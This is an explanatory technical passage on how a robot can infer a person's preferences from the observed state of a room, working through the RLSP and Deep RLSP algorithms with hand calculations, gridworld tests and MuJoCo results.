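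A longer history strengthens the evidence that Alice cares about the vase but weakens the evidence that she is keen on apples. If the basket was empty 40 days ago, a keen Alice would have filled it by now, so the likelihood of finding just two apples if she were keen falls to less than one in a billion. Mild interest now has a probability above 0.99. Shah and colleagues noticed the same pattern when they gave RLSP too long a horizon. The longer Alice was assumed to have been acting, the more firmly RLSP inferred that she wanted the vase left alone, and the lower its estimate of how much she cared about apples.

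### Why the evidence is better at showing what to leave alone

Each day that Alice spends near the vase is another chance for it to break, so the longer it stays intact, the more evidence there is that she wants to keep it that way. With a goal she has yet to reach, only progress is evidence that she wants it, and each day without progress is evidence that she doesn't. But illness, lack of money or a more urgent job can interrupt progress on something a person wants.

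Some wishes leave no trace. Lindner and Shah give the example of Bob, whose room is a mess because he is too busy to clean it. The mess sets an upper limit on how much tidiness was worth to him while he was busy, but it doesn't show a robot how clean he would ideally like the room to be. Bob would most welcome the robot's help with goals like this, because he has not achieved them himself.

Even when a goal leaves a trace, the trace may not show what would complete the goal. Alice may want the basket full, or she may have needed only two apples for a pie and finished picking. The vase doesn't have this ambiguity, since keeping it intact means the same thing tomorrow as it does today.

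This also helps explain why doing nothing is often a good default. If Alice has arranged ten books on a shelf in the order she likes, each of the 45 possible swaps of two books spoils the order. If the books were in random order, a random swap would be as likely to bring them closer to her preferred order as to take them further from it. Alice has already made the easy improvements, so a change made without knowing her wishes will probably make things worse. Shah and Krasheninnikov argue more generally that most ways of changing a world people have already arranged for themselves will be bad, so doing nothing will often, "though not always", be among the robot's better options.

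*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) builds a measure of harm on a similar contrast. The baseline value is the value people get if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want, such as one in which the world is randomly rearranged at every step. In a world that people have improved, the orthogonal value is typically far lower than the baseline. An agent does harm when its results fall below the baseline, and the harm is more catastrophic the closer they come to the orthogonal value. A robot that knocks over a vase falls only slightly below the baseline. The baseline also includes whatever people go on doing without the agent, such as Alice looking after her room while the robot stands still.

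Researchers who try to limit side effects have used inaction as a baseline for some time. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) defines this baseline as the state the environment would have reached if the agent had done nothing, and an agent can then lose points for departing from it. Shah and colleagues find this baseline appealing because people have already arranged the starting state to suit themselves.

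An inaction baseline works badly when doing nothing leads to a bad outcome, as *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) points out. If a vase is about to fall off a conveyor belt, the baseline contains a broken vase. An agent assigned to rescue the vase would lose points for keeping it whole, so the agent has a reason to avoid the task, or to rescue the vase and then let it break. The case for inaction also disappears when nobody deliberately arranged the current state. If movers have just filled Alice's shelf at random, a robot that rearranges the books doesn't undo any of her work.

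## Compute the inference when every possible past can be listed

The hand calculation for the vase compared three hypotheses and used an invented chance of breaking for each. RLSP replaces those chances with a model of how Alice behaves and considers every possible setting of the weights θ instead of only three hypotheses.

Before presenting the algorithm, Shah and Krasheninnikov describe two procedures that should work but would take far too long. In the first, the robot simulates what Alice would do under every possible reward function and keeps the functions that would plausibly leave the room as the robot found it. In the second, the robot considers every past that could have produced the room, infers the reward function that best explains each past, and gives more weight to reward functions that explain many pasts. RLSP turns this idea into a calculation that a computer can finish if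 the world is small.

The designer has to supply a list of states and actions, the dynamics, the features, the horizon T, and either the start state or a probability for each possible start state. Shah and colleagues call known dynamics and hand-coded features unrealistic assumptions, but they need both because the robot sees only one state. Without the dynamics, the robot could hardly tell whether Alice's actions affected the state it sees.

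### How Alice chooses

Alice acts for T steps, from the start state $s_{-T}$ to the observed state $s_0$, and each state $s$ she passes through gives her a reward $\theta \cdot f(s)$, the weighted sum of its features. The model of her choices comes from maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the person in this model as maximising total reward plus a bonus for randomising between actions. The bonus allows for mistakes, since without it a single wrong step could rule out Alice's true reward function.

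Three formulas define her policy:

$$Q_t(s,a) = \theta \cdot f(s) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t+1}(s')$$

$$V_t(s) = \ln \sum_a \exp Q_t(s,a)$$

$$\pi_t(a \mid s) = \exp\big(Q_t(s,a) - V_t(s)\big)$$

$Q_t(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ at time $t$, which is the reward for being in $s$ plus the average value of the states the action could lead to. $V_t(s)$ is the value of being in $s$ at time $t$. It is a "soft" maximum of the action values, whereas an ordinary planner would use the value of the best action. If one action is worth 10 and the other 0, the soft maximum is 10.00005, almost the same as the ordinary maximum. If both are worth 10, it is 10.69, and the extra 0.69 is a bonus for having two equally good options.

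The computation, called soft value iteration, starts at the last step, where there is no future left to value, and works backwards to the first. The third formula then gives the probability $\pi_t(a \mid s)$ of each action, which is the Boltzmann rule from earlier with β fixed at 1. Fixing β loses no generality, because doubling β has the same effect on Alice's behaviour as doubling all her weights. But it means a large inferred weight can reflect either a strong preference or very consistent behaviour, and RLSP cannot distinguish between them.

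### Add up the histories

A history, $\tau$, is one complete sequence of states and actions from $s_{-T}$ to $s_0$. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its start state, of each action Alice takes, and of each result of those actions. The robot sees only the last state, so RLSP adds up the probabilities of all the histories that end there:

$$P(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} P(s_{-T}) \prod_{t=-T}^{-1} \pi_t(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

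As in the hand calculation, dust does not affect the result, because it settles regardless of what Alice does. But an intact vase in a busy room is unlikely unless θ penalises breaking it.

The calculation is simpler in worlds without chance. Gleave and Toyer prove that if each action has only one possible result and the start state is known, the probability of a history is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. They warn against using this formula when results depend on chance, because it can give a very high probability to a history that has a high reward only through luck. It treats Alice as if she could choose to be lucky, and so models her as someone who seeks out risks. Soft value iteration avoids this error by averaging over each action's possible results.

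### Two steps past a vase

The shortcut makes a small example easy to solve by hand. Suppose the room has only two states: the vase is intact or it is broken. At each step Alice either walks around the vase or walks through it and breaks it, and a broken vase stays broken. The only feature is 1 when the vase is broken and 0 when it is intact, and θ is its weight. The vase was intact at the start and is still intact when the robot arrives.

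If T = 1, there are two histories. Going round earns 0 and walking through earns θ, so the probability of finding the vase intact is

$$P(\text{intact} \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\theta}}$$

An indifferent Alice, with θ = 0, leaves the vase intact half the time. At θ = −2 she does so 88% of the time. The probability keeps rising as θ falls, so the best-fitting weight is minus infinity, which is an absurd conclusion to draw from one step.

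A prior on θ solves this problem. Shah and colleagues use a Gaussian prior, the bell-shaped curve, which makes very large weights improbable before the robot looks at the room. With a standard normal prior (mean 0, standard deviation 1), the best θ is the one that maximises

$$-\ln(1 + e^{\theta}) - \frac{\theta^2}{2}$$

Setting the slope to zero gives $\theta = -e^{\theta}/(1+e^{\theta})$, so $\theta$ is about −0.40. Its size depends heavily on the prior. If the prior's standard deviation were 2, the same observation would give about −1.04.

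With T = 2 there are four histories:

| First step | Second step | Steps that end with a broken vase | Relative probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round | Round | 0 | $1$ |
| Round | Through | 1 | $e^{\theta}$ |
| Through | Round | 2 | $e^{2\theta}$ |
| Through | Through | 2 | $e^{2\theta}$ |

Only one of them leaves the vase intact, so

$$P(\text{intact} \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\theta} + 2e^{2\theta}}$$

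An indifferent Alice now leaves the vase intact only a quarter of the time. With the standard normal prior, the best θ is about −0.73, so one more step near the vase nearly doubles the inferred dislike of breaking it.

The weight grows more slowly as the horizon lengthens, reaching about −1.16 at T = 10 and levelling off near −1.17. An Alice who looks many steps ahead knows that if she breaks the vase early, she will live with the pieces for a long time, so even a moderate dislike of them is enough to keep her away from the vase.

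If the robot had found the vase broken after two steps, the best θ would be about +0.29. RLSP would infer only a slight preference for broken vases, because an indifferent Alice breaks the vase in three of the four histories.

### Improve the weights step by step

With several features and thousands of states, nobody can solve for θ by hand. RLSP uses gradient ascent instead. It starts with some set of weights, computes the gradient, which is the direction in which the log of the likelihood rises fastest, changes the weights a little in that direction, and repeats. Shah and colleagues show that the gradient has a simple form:

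$$\nabla_\theta \ln P(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid s_0, \theta)\; \nabla_\theta \ln P(\tau \mid \theta)$$

The last factor is the gradient that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would use if someone had watched Alice live through the history τ. The factor before it is the probability that τ happened, given the observed state and the current weights. RLSP therefore averages the inverse reinforcement learning gradient over every possible past, weighting each one by this probability.

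In a world without chance, the gradient for one history is the total of its features minus Alice's expected total from the same start state under the current weights. In the two-step example with θ = 0, all four histories are equally probable, and an average of 1.25 steps end with a broken vase. If the robot finds the vase intact, only one history is possible, with 0 such steps, so the gradient is 0 − 1.25 = −1.25 and θ goes down. If the robot finds the vase broken, three histories are possible, with 1, 2 and 2 such steps. Their average is about 1.67, so the gradient is about 0.42 and θ goes up. In both cases, the prior adds −θ to the gradient, which pulls the weight back towards zero.

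When actions have partly random outcomes, the gradient for a history includes a correction for luck. Suppose Alice opens a window and the wind unexpectedly blows the vase over. If we simply counted broken vases, we would wrongly infer that she wanted it broken. The correction compares what happened with the average of what could have happened. Earlier versions of the method omitted it because luck evens out over many demonstrations. RLSP has only one observation, so Shah and colleagues derived the exact gradient.

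### Avoid listing the histories one by one

The number of histories grows very quickly. Someone with five possible actions can carry them out in about 95 trillion different sequences over 20 steps. But many of these sequences pass through the same states, so RLSP can combine them as it goes along. It keeps two quantities for each state and updates them one step at a time:

$$p_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s,a} p_t(s)\, \pi_t(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s,a)$$

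$$G_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \pi_t(a \mid s)\, \big[\,p_t(s)\, g_t(s,a) + G_t(s)\,\big]$$

The first, $p_t(s)$, is the probability that Alice is in state $s$ at time $t$. The second, $G_t(s)$, starts at zero and sums the gradient contributions of all the histories that have reached $s$ by then. The term $g_t(s,a)$ is how much taking action $a$ changes Alice's expected feature total. When the calculation reaches the present, the gradient is $G_0(s_0)$ divided by $p_0(s_0)$.

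In the two-step example with θ = 0, the expected number of steps that end with a broken vase is 1.25. Going round at the first step lowers this to 0.5, a change of −0.75, and going round again lowers it to 0, a change of −0.5. The changes add up to −1.25, the same gradient as before.

In a world with 1,000 states, five actions and no randomness, 20 steps of this forward pass take about 100,000 small updates, so the number of histories is no longer the obstacle. But the computer still has to list the states, and twenty objects that may each be whole or broken have over a million combinations, before counting Alice's possible positions.

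RLSP returns only the best set of weights, with no measure of how certain they are. In the vase example with T = 1, the best weight is −0.40, but the probability that θ is negative has risen only from 50% to about 67%. With T = 2, it is about 83%. Shah and colleagues also describe a version that estimates the whole distribution by random sampling, but they did not test it further because it was slower and noisier in initial experiments. They suggest that a robot with the full distribution could act more cautiously, or ask Alice about the features it is unsure of.

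### A simpler likelihood that treats the state as a choice

Jeon and colleagues describe a more direct way to interpret the state of a room. They treat many kinds of evidence, such as an instruction, a correction or a decision to switch the robot off, as a choice from a set of options. For the state of a room, the options are all the states that the room could have been in, and the model treats Alice as having picked $s_0$ from among them:

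$$P(s_0 \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, \bar R(s_0)\big)}{\sum_{s} \exp\big(\beta\, \bar R(s)\big)}$$

Here $\bar R(s)$ is the unweighted average of the total rewards of the histories that end in $s$. RLSP adds up the probabilities of histories, whereas this formula averages their rewards inside the exponential. Jeon and colleagues call the formula "almost the same as the original" and note that the two would be equivalent only if a linear rule replaced the Boltzmann one.

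With β = 1 and T = 1, the choice model gives the same answer as RLSP for the vase, because only one history leads to each state. With T = 2, the three histories that break the vase have an average reward of 5θ/3, so the probability of an intact vase is $1/(1+e^{5\theta/3})$. The best θ is about −0.50, compared with −0.73 for RLSP. Under the choice model, an indifferent Alice is equally likely to leave the vase intact or broken, even though three of her four possible histories break it.

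The difference is more serious when dust is involved. Suppose there is a single step, and dust settles on the vase with probability 95% whatever Alice does. RLSP gives a dusty vase a likelihood of 0.95 for every θ, so the weight on dust stays at zero. The choice model treats a dusty vase as the option Alice picked, and the best weight on dust is about +0.40. Its formula accounts for which histories are possible but not how probable they are, so using it can lead us to infer that Alice wanted something that happened by itself.

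RLSP is a better model of a room than the choice model wherever its sum is feasible to compute, because Alice chooses her actions and the state follows from them. The choice model is appealing because it gives all kinds of evidence the same form, and a robot can combine several pieces of evidence by multiplying their likelihoods. But a robot could include RLSP's likelihood in the same product.

### Tests in small grid worlds

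RLSP's inferred reward is hard to test on its own. The inference assumes that Alice was pursuing her reward when she reached $s_0$, so the inferred reward will probably be highest at $s_0$, and a robot that follows it may just stand still. Shah and colleagues therefore tested whether the inferred reward could correct a faulty instruction. They built five gridworlds (rooms divided into squares) and gave each a true reward and a specified reward that left something out. The robot planned with a sum of the specified and inferred rewards, and the researchers measured how much of the true reward it obtained compared with the best possible policy. In the main tests, the researchers gave RLSP the start state.

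The researchers compared RLSP with three other methods. The first uses the specified reward alone. The second adds a penalty for any change in the features from their values in $s_0$. The third uses relative reachability, an impact penalty for making other states harder to reach than they would have been if the robot had done nothing. They tuned the balance between the specified reward and the additional term for all the methods.

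| Method | Vase room | Toy train | Apples | Batteries (easy) | Batteries (hard) | Far-away vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specified reward only | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Penalty for changed features | Succeeds | Fails | Fails | Only if the penalty is small | Fails | Succeeds |
| Relative reachability | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Only if the penalty is small | Fails | Succeeds |
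| RLSP | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The vase room is Alice's room. The specified reward is her request, and the true reward adds a weight of −1 on broken vases. RLSP infers a negative weight on broken vases, and the robot takes the detour. Both penalties also protect the vase, because breaking it is a change and cannot be undone.

The toy train tests whether a method can separate what Alice did from what happens by itself. A train runs around a track in the room and breaks if the robot steps on it. RLSP infers that Alice dislikes broken trains, but it puts no weight on the train's position, because no preference about the position helps to explain the observed state. The robot with the penalty for changed features immediately breaks the train, because the train's position is one of those features and a broken train no longer moves.

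The apple world has three trees and a basket that started empty and now holds two apples. The specified reward is zero everywhere, so the robot has to infer its whole task from the observed state. RLSP infers a positive weight on apples in the basket, and the robot continues harvesting. The two penalties can only discourage change, so neither leads the robot to pick an apple.

The battery world contains a side effect that Alice wants. The train, now unbreakable, stops if it runs for 10 steps without a new battery. There were two batteries at the start and now there is one, and the train is running. The specified reward includes keeping the train running in the easy version, but covers only the purple door in the hard version. RLSP infers that Alice wants the train to run. Its robot picks up the battery and waits at the purple door, leaving only to deliver the battery to the train. Both penalties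 treat using a battery as damage, so in the hard version their robots let the train stop.

In the main tests, RLSP fails only with the far-away vase, which, like the one in the alcove, stands off Alice's routes but directly on the robot's path. Histories in which she breaks it are so improbable that they hardly affect the likelihood, so RLSP infers a weight close to zero and the robot breaks the vase. The intact vase is weak evidence, and Lindner and Shah say that an algorithm should learn nothing significant from it. The robot fails because it acts on that weak evidence as if Alice were known to be indifferent.

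In 2021 Lindner and Shah used the same worlds to check whether simulating the past was necessary. They tried a simpler method that skips the simulation and makes the weights proportional to the features of the observed state, on the principle that whatever is there must be good. It failed in several worlds. In the vase room the feature is the number of broken vases, which was zero, so its weight was zero and the robot had no reason to avoid breaking the vase. Counting unbroken vases instead would probably have fixed that, but a method that depends on such a detail is fragile. In the battery world the weights favored leaving the remaining battery unused. The robot did collect apples with this method, but it was also rewarded for staying near its original position, so it avoided the farthest tree.

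These worlds are tiny, and the researchers designed them to demonstrate particular properties of the algorithm. They show that a single state can contain enough information to correct or even replace an instruction when the robot knows the dynamics and has suitable features. They do not measure how often the method would succeed in real homes.

### Preferences that Alice does not have

RLSP also learned some weights that don't reflect Alice's wishes. In the vase room it inferred that she slightly likes carpets, because the routes to her door usually cross them. In the apple world it inferred that she dislikes apples on trees and slightly likes carrying apples. In the battery world it inferred that she dislikes batteries. One battery was gone and the train was running, and Alice would have left nearly the same evidence whether she wanted to get rid of batteries or keep the train running.

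Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning has this problem too, as the carpet on Alice's detour showed. Several reward functions can fit a person's behaviour equally well, and Gleave and Toyer point out that some of them would lead to different behaviour, perhaps only in situations where nobody has watched the person.

The false weights did no harm in the tests, because the robot stayed in the same small world, where they led to the same actions as the real preferences. They could matter elsewhere. In a house with a drawer full of spare batteries, for example, the robot's dislike of batteries would give it a reason to throw them away. Seeing Alice's effects on several rooms should help, since a false explanation that fits one room will often fail in another. For ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a 2022 proof that if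 the environments' dynamics differ enough, the learned reward is guaranteed to transfer, even if it is never fully identified.

### When the start state is unknown

A robot will rarely know what the room was like when Alice began. Shah and colleagues repeated the tests with a uniform prior, which makes every possible start state equally probable. The robot behaved as well as before in the worlds where RLSP had succeeded, and it now avoided the far-away vase too.

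Uncertainty about where Alice started helped because it added histories in which the vase was in her way. When RLSP was given her actual starting point, the bottom left corner, none of her reasonable routes to the black door went near the vase. With a uniform prior, she might have started at the purple door, where the shortest path to the black door runs over the vase. The vase is unlikely to be intact in those histories unless she cares about it, so RLSP inferred a negative weight.

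This success was partly luck. Alice really did start in the corner, so the robot credited her with avoiding a vase that she never came near. It would have drawn the same conclusion if she had been indifferent to the vase, so her behaviour did not provide the evidence. In a room with a fragile object, wrongly inferring that she wants to avoid it leads only to a slightly longer walk.

The other inferred weights changed in small ways. The fondness for carpets disappeared, because many of the added histories never cross one. The weight on broken vases in the original vase room weakened, because some start states give Alice no chance to break the vase. The weight on apples also shrank, because the basket might already have held one or two apples at the start, so that Alice picked fewer and was presumably less keen. In the battery world, the possible histories now included some where the train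 started almost out of power and Alice let it stop although she could have supplied a battery. RLSP therefore gave a very small positive weight to the train losing its charge, but the robot still delivered the battery.

In the two-step example, not knowing the start state matters only if the vase is broken now. If the vase is intact now, it must have been intact at the start, so the best θ is still −0.73. If it is broken, it may have been broken all along, so giving each start state a probability of one half reduces the inferred fondness for broken vases from 0.29 to about 0.15.

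### How long Alice has been acting

RLSP also needs the horizon, which the robot will usually have to guess. Shah and colleagues varied the assumed horizon and measured how much true reward the robot obtained. They used the uniform prior for this test because, with a known start state, often no history of the assumed length led from that state to the observed one.

The results were worse when the horizon was too short. If Alice had taken only one or two actions, they could have served many different goals, so RLSP would remain uncertain about her reward even if the robot knew exactly which actions she took.

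When the horizon was too long, RLSP still learned to protect the vase but underestimated Alice's interest in apples, for the reasons the hand calculations showed.

More strangely, the inference became worse in the battery world, because hardly any reward function explains the only possible history. A train that has had only one new battery in 100 steps must have stood still for most of that time. Since it is running now, Alice must have left the battery unused until the 98th step and then put it in.

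Shah and colleagues found that as the horizon became less accurate, the robot's performance fell gradually to what it would have achieved with the specified reward alone. They conclude that RLSP did no harm even with the wrong horizon. But they warn that this may hold only in gridworlds, since real people make long plans with many parts, and a robot that sees only the end of such a plan might infer bad rewards. Lindner and Shah, however, say that a wrong horizon could cause bad results in the exact algorithm.

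The horizon also sets the end of Alice's plan. RLSP assumes that she plans only up to $s_0$, so nothing after the robot's arrival matters to her. This makes her less careful towards the end. In the two-step example with θ = −0.73, she goes round the vase with probability 76% at the first step but only 67% at the second, because by then a broken vase would lower her reward for just one step. A real Alice would expect to go on living in the room. The assumption also distorts inference from unfinished work. If the robot arrives when she has painted half a wall, RLSP must treat the half-painted wall as the final result of her plan.

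*Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023) removes the fixed horizon. Its method covers pasts of every possible length and allows for the person still being on the way to a goal when the robot sees them.

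## Compute it when possible pasts must be sampled

RLSP needs a complete list of states, which most worlds don't have. The half-cheetah, a simulated flat, two-legged robot used to test learning algorithms, has a state of 17 numbers for its posture and speeds. Each number can take any value in a range, so nobody can list the states. Even if we rounded every number to one of ten levels, there would be 10¹⁷ states, and RLSP would have to update each one at every step. RLSP also needs the dynamics, which, as Shah and colleagues point out, a robot cannot learn from a single state.

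Lindner and Shah addressed the first problem in 2021 with Deep RLSP, which samples a few hundred likely pasts instead of summing over all of them. It replaces the exact algorithm's tables with neural networks. It still needs a simulator that shows what each action does, so it only partly solves the second problem.

### Run the world backwards

A planning robot often simulates the future by alternating between two models. Its policy picks an action, its dynamics model predicts the next state, and so on. Deep RLSP does this in reverse. An inverse policy takes a state and gives the probability of each action that could have led to it. An inverse dynamics model takes the state and that action and predicts the state before. Alternating between them from $s_0$ produces one possible past:

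$$P(\tau \mid s_0, \theta) = \prod_{t=-T}^{-1} \pi^{-1}(a_t \mid s_{t+1})\; P^{-1}(s_t \mid a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $\pi^{-1}$ is the inverse policy and $P^{-1}$ is the inverse dynamics model, and neither is a reciprocal. The formula works one step at a time because, in a Markov decision process, once the state at one moment is known, later moments add no information about earlier ones.

Each backward run ends in a possible start state. From there, Deep RLSP runs the ordinary policy forwards for the same number of steps and compares the features along the way:

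$$\nabla_\theta \ln P(s_0 \mid \theta) \approx \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t f(s_t)\Big]}_{\text{backward runs}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t f(s'_t)\Big]}_{\text{forward runs}}$$

The backward runs show what Alice must have done, and the forward runs show what she would do if θ were her reward. If the two differ, θ moves towards the features of the backward runs; otherwise it doesn't change.

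In the two-step vase example with θ = 0 and an intact vase, the exact gradient was −1.25. An estimate from 200 forward runs would usually be within about 0.1 of it.

The formula leaves out RLSP's correction for luck. Lindner and Shah dropped it because it takes a lot of computation and averages to zero over everything that might have happened, but it need not average to zero over the pasts that end in $s_0$. Suppose wind knocks over an intact vase with 5% probability whatever Alice does, and the robot finds it broken one step later. Every backward run ends with a broken vase and only 5% of the forward runs do, so the difference is 0.95 and Deep RLSP infers that Alice likes broken vases, although the exact gradient is zero. The omission does little harm in the physics simulator that Lindner and Shah used, where chance plays almost no part, but it could do a lot of harm in a house.

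### The training loop

The whole procedure goes like this:

1. Let the simulated robot move at random and record what happens. No person takes part.
2. Learn the features from 100 of these random runs. Lindner and Shah used a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to encode each state as a list of numbers (30 in this case) and to reconstruct the state from the list. Those numbers serve as the features.
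3. Train the inverse dynamics model on 1,000 random runs.
4. Train a policy for the current θ. The training method, soft actor-critic, adds a bonus for randomness to the reward, so the policy fits the Boltzmann model of Alice.
5. Train the inverse policy on the behaviour of that policy.
6. Simulate 200 pasts backwards from $s_0$, simulate forwards from where they lead, and move θ by the difference in features.
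7. Return to step 4.

Step 5 has to happen again whenever θ changes, because how Alice probably arrived at a state depends on what she wants.

The horizon starts at one step and grows by one whenever the gradient becomes small, or after ten updates, until it reaches ten steps. Short backward and forward runs are easier to match, and the models' errors build up less over them. Lindner and Shah found this gradual lengthening crucial.

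Lindner and Shah could be flexible about the horizon T because they gave up information about the start state. In their example, a robot that sees Alice leaving San Francisco airport should infer a different flight if it knows she started in New York than if it knows she started in Tokyo. To use this knowledge, the inverse models would have to train only on runs that begin in the right place and last exactly T steps. Lindner and Shah instead trained them on a mixture of runs, which makes a wrong T less harmful but means the backward runs can lead to places where Alice never was. In principle, the algorithm could even infer a past in which she started in $s_0$ and did nothing. This did not happen in their tests, and giving more weight to backward runs that ended near the true start state made little difference overall.

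### Why the features come first

It might seem simpler to let one neural network learn the features and the reward together. Lindner and Shah explain that this would fail because a single state contains too little information to show which features matter. The network would probably learn a degenerate reward such as

$$R(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s = s_0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

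Few rewards would explain the evidence better. If Alice wanted the room in exactly this state, it makes sense that the robot finds it that way. But this reward is useless for deciding what to do. The robot's own position is part of the state, so the robot would lose its reward as soon as it set off for the purple door. It would also have no reason to prefer a moved vase to a broken one, since every state other than $s_0$ gets zero reward.

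Fixing the features first rules this out. In the vase room, many states share the same feature values, so a weighted sum of those values cannot single out $s_0$. The algorithm therefore has to explain the room in terms of vases, carpets and doors.

The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of features, and Shah has wondered whether a good set of features is more like a fact about the world or more like a value. He had no such doubt about the dynamics, since whether a vase breaks when someone steps on it is a fact that a capable AI system should be able to learn. Some features seem factual in the same way. A broken vase behaves differently from a whole one, so the distinction is useful to any system that predicts the world well. But Shah also suspected that such features may seem natural only because people already use them to understand the world.

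He hoped to test this by having an algorithm learn features without human guidance, and Deep RLSP is a small test of that kind. Features learned from random motion were good enough for some simulated robots, but Lindner and Shah kept the hand-written features for Alice's gridworlds. A network that learns from movement alone can't distinguish the purple door in those gridworlds from other squares, because the door is just a location that matters because Alice wants someone to go there.

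An autoencoder also prioritizes features by how much they help to reconstruct the state. Drawing the curtains changes far more of a photograph of Alice's room than a hairline crack in the vase does, but Alice may care only about the crack.

Another option is to take the features from people. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (Fashae, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes household arrangements by four considerations: whether an item fits the space, whether it is easy to reach if someone uses it often, whether it sits with related items, and whether it is where people would expect to find it. The distance between a cup and the person who drinks from it every morning is a plain fact, but picking out that distance from all the others in a kitchen requires knowing something about how people live.

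So each feature can be factual, but choosing which features to list requires a judgement about what might matter, because the inferred reward cannot express a preference about anything the list leaves out. Making the list longer doesn't avoid this judgement, because with enough features the robot can again single out $s_0$, and the degenerate reward comes back.

### What Deep RLSP learned from one state

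As a first check, Lindner and Shah ran Deep RLSP in the gridworlds from 2019 and got the same behaviour as the exact algorithm produced, including the failure to learn anything about the far-away vase. The check was lenient because they raised the weight of the inferred reward from zero until the robot's behaviour changed, knowing that the specified reward alone would always give the wrong behaviour.

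The main tests used MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The inverted pendulum is a pole that the agent must keep upright, the half-cheetah runs forwards or backwards, and the hopper moves on one leg. For each task, the researchers trained a policy on the true reward and took 1, 10 or 50 states from its behaviour. Deep RLSP had to infer the reward from those states alone. As Lindner and Shah note, this is a little easier than learning from a photograph, because each state includes each joint's speed as well as its position.

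The researchers then trained a new policy on the inferred reward (for 2 million steps with the cheetah) and scored it by the true reward. They did this three times for each setting, with different random seeds.

They also tried the simpler method that had failed in several of the gridworlds, which rewards the robot for resembling the observed state:

$$\theta = \frac{f(s_0)}{\lVert f(s_0) \rVert}$$

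Another comparison was with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy until a second network can no longer distinguish its behaviour from the examples. GAIL received more information, since each observed state came with an action and the following state.

The scores from a single observed state were as follows, with standard errors in brackets:

| Task | Policy trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP | Resemblance to the observed state | GAIL |
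|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1,000 | 303 (299) | 6 (2) | 1,000 (0) |
| Cheetah, forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 (2,073) | 6,466 (3,343) | −288 (55) |
| Cheetah, backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 (2,733) | 12,443 (645) | −335 (46) |
| Hopper, run ends at a fall | 3,274 | 68 (8) | 99 (45) | 991 (9) |
| Hopper, falls cost points | 3,363 | 1,850 (634) | 2,537 (363) | 990 (9) |

Deep RLSP learned from one state, without anyone describing the task, and got about a third of the available score for running forwards. An earlier method that learns from human judgements needed 750 comparisons between video clips to teach the cheetah to run. But the single state came from a robot that could already run.

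The hopper did hop, but it tended to fall forwards. When a fall ended the run, GAIL's hopper scored better because it stood still or fell over slowly.

The resemblance method's results weaken the case for Deep RLSP. With standard errors this large, the two methods' forward scores don't clearly differ. Deep RLSP was slightly ahead on average with 10 states (6,917 against 6,245) and 50 states (6,078 against 4,504), but again without a clear difference. At running backwards, the resemblance method reached 93% of the score of the policy trained on the true reward, more than twice Deep RLSP's result, and it kept a large lead with 10 and 50 states.

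On the pendulum, Deep RLSP kept the pole up in about three runs out of nine, and the resemblance method in none. Deep RLSP's average score of 303 has a standard error of 299, which is possible for three non-negative scores only if one is around 900 and the other two are close to zero. The results from 10 and 50 states have the same pattern. Deep RLSP also needed help from an expert policy. A pole that moves at random falls at once, so the researchers had to add the expert's runs to the training data for the inverse dynamics model to learn what a balanced pole looks like.

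Simulating the past helps most clearly with behaviour that is hard to describe in a reward function. Lindner and Shah used an algorithm that discovers skills by itself to produce two cheetah skills: balancing on the front leg while moving slowly forward, and making big leaps. From one state of the balancing skill, Deep RLSP learned to balance on the front leg and edge forward in small jumps, although the cheetah sometimes fell over or touched the ground with its head. The resemblance method produced nothing like the balancing skill. Given one example, GAIL balanced the cheetah on its front leg and head together, and it hardly moved.

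Leaping was harder to learn. The policy that Deep RLSP learned from one state hopped erratically, while the one learned from 10 states jumped somewhat further and the one learned from 50 came fairly close to the original. The researchers suggest that a state from a balancing cheetah is more informative because its joints are moving slowly, which rules out a flip. A cheetah flying through the air at high speed could be in the middle of many different movements.

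They judged these skills by watching videos because there was no true reward to score them by. They also trained a network to tell the learned skills from the originals, but it could not separate even the methods that looked very bad. The successful balancing came from the policy that Deep RLSP had trained while inferring the reward. When the researchers trained a new policy thoroughly on the inferred reward, it tended to fall over or do forward flips, so the reward had captured the skill only roughly.

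### When the past matters

Running is visible in a single state. If the learned features reflect speed, a robot rewarded for having more of the features it saw in that state will run as fast as it can. Simulating the past then adds little except the errors of several more models. Lindner and Shah also conclude that one state specifies running very well, even without information about the dynamics.

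Balancing is different because a pole or a cheetah on one leg falls over if nobody does anything. An upright state might be part of successful balancing or the middle of a fall. You need to know the dynamics to tell that staying upright takes constant correction. That correction is effort in the earlier sense, as was supplying the toy train with a battery, which the resemblance method also failed to detect.

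In a home, the main reason to simulate the past is to separate what a person did on purpose from what happened anyway. The MuJoCo tests don't cover this, because the cheetah runs alone across flat ground, where nothing like dust gathers. Only the gridworlds tested it, and there the researchers supplied the features. The "human" in the MuJoCo tests was also a trained policy with the same body as the robot, so the robot could copy the inferred behaviour directly. Alice's robot would have to translate her preferences into its own actions.

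### Errors build up on the way back

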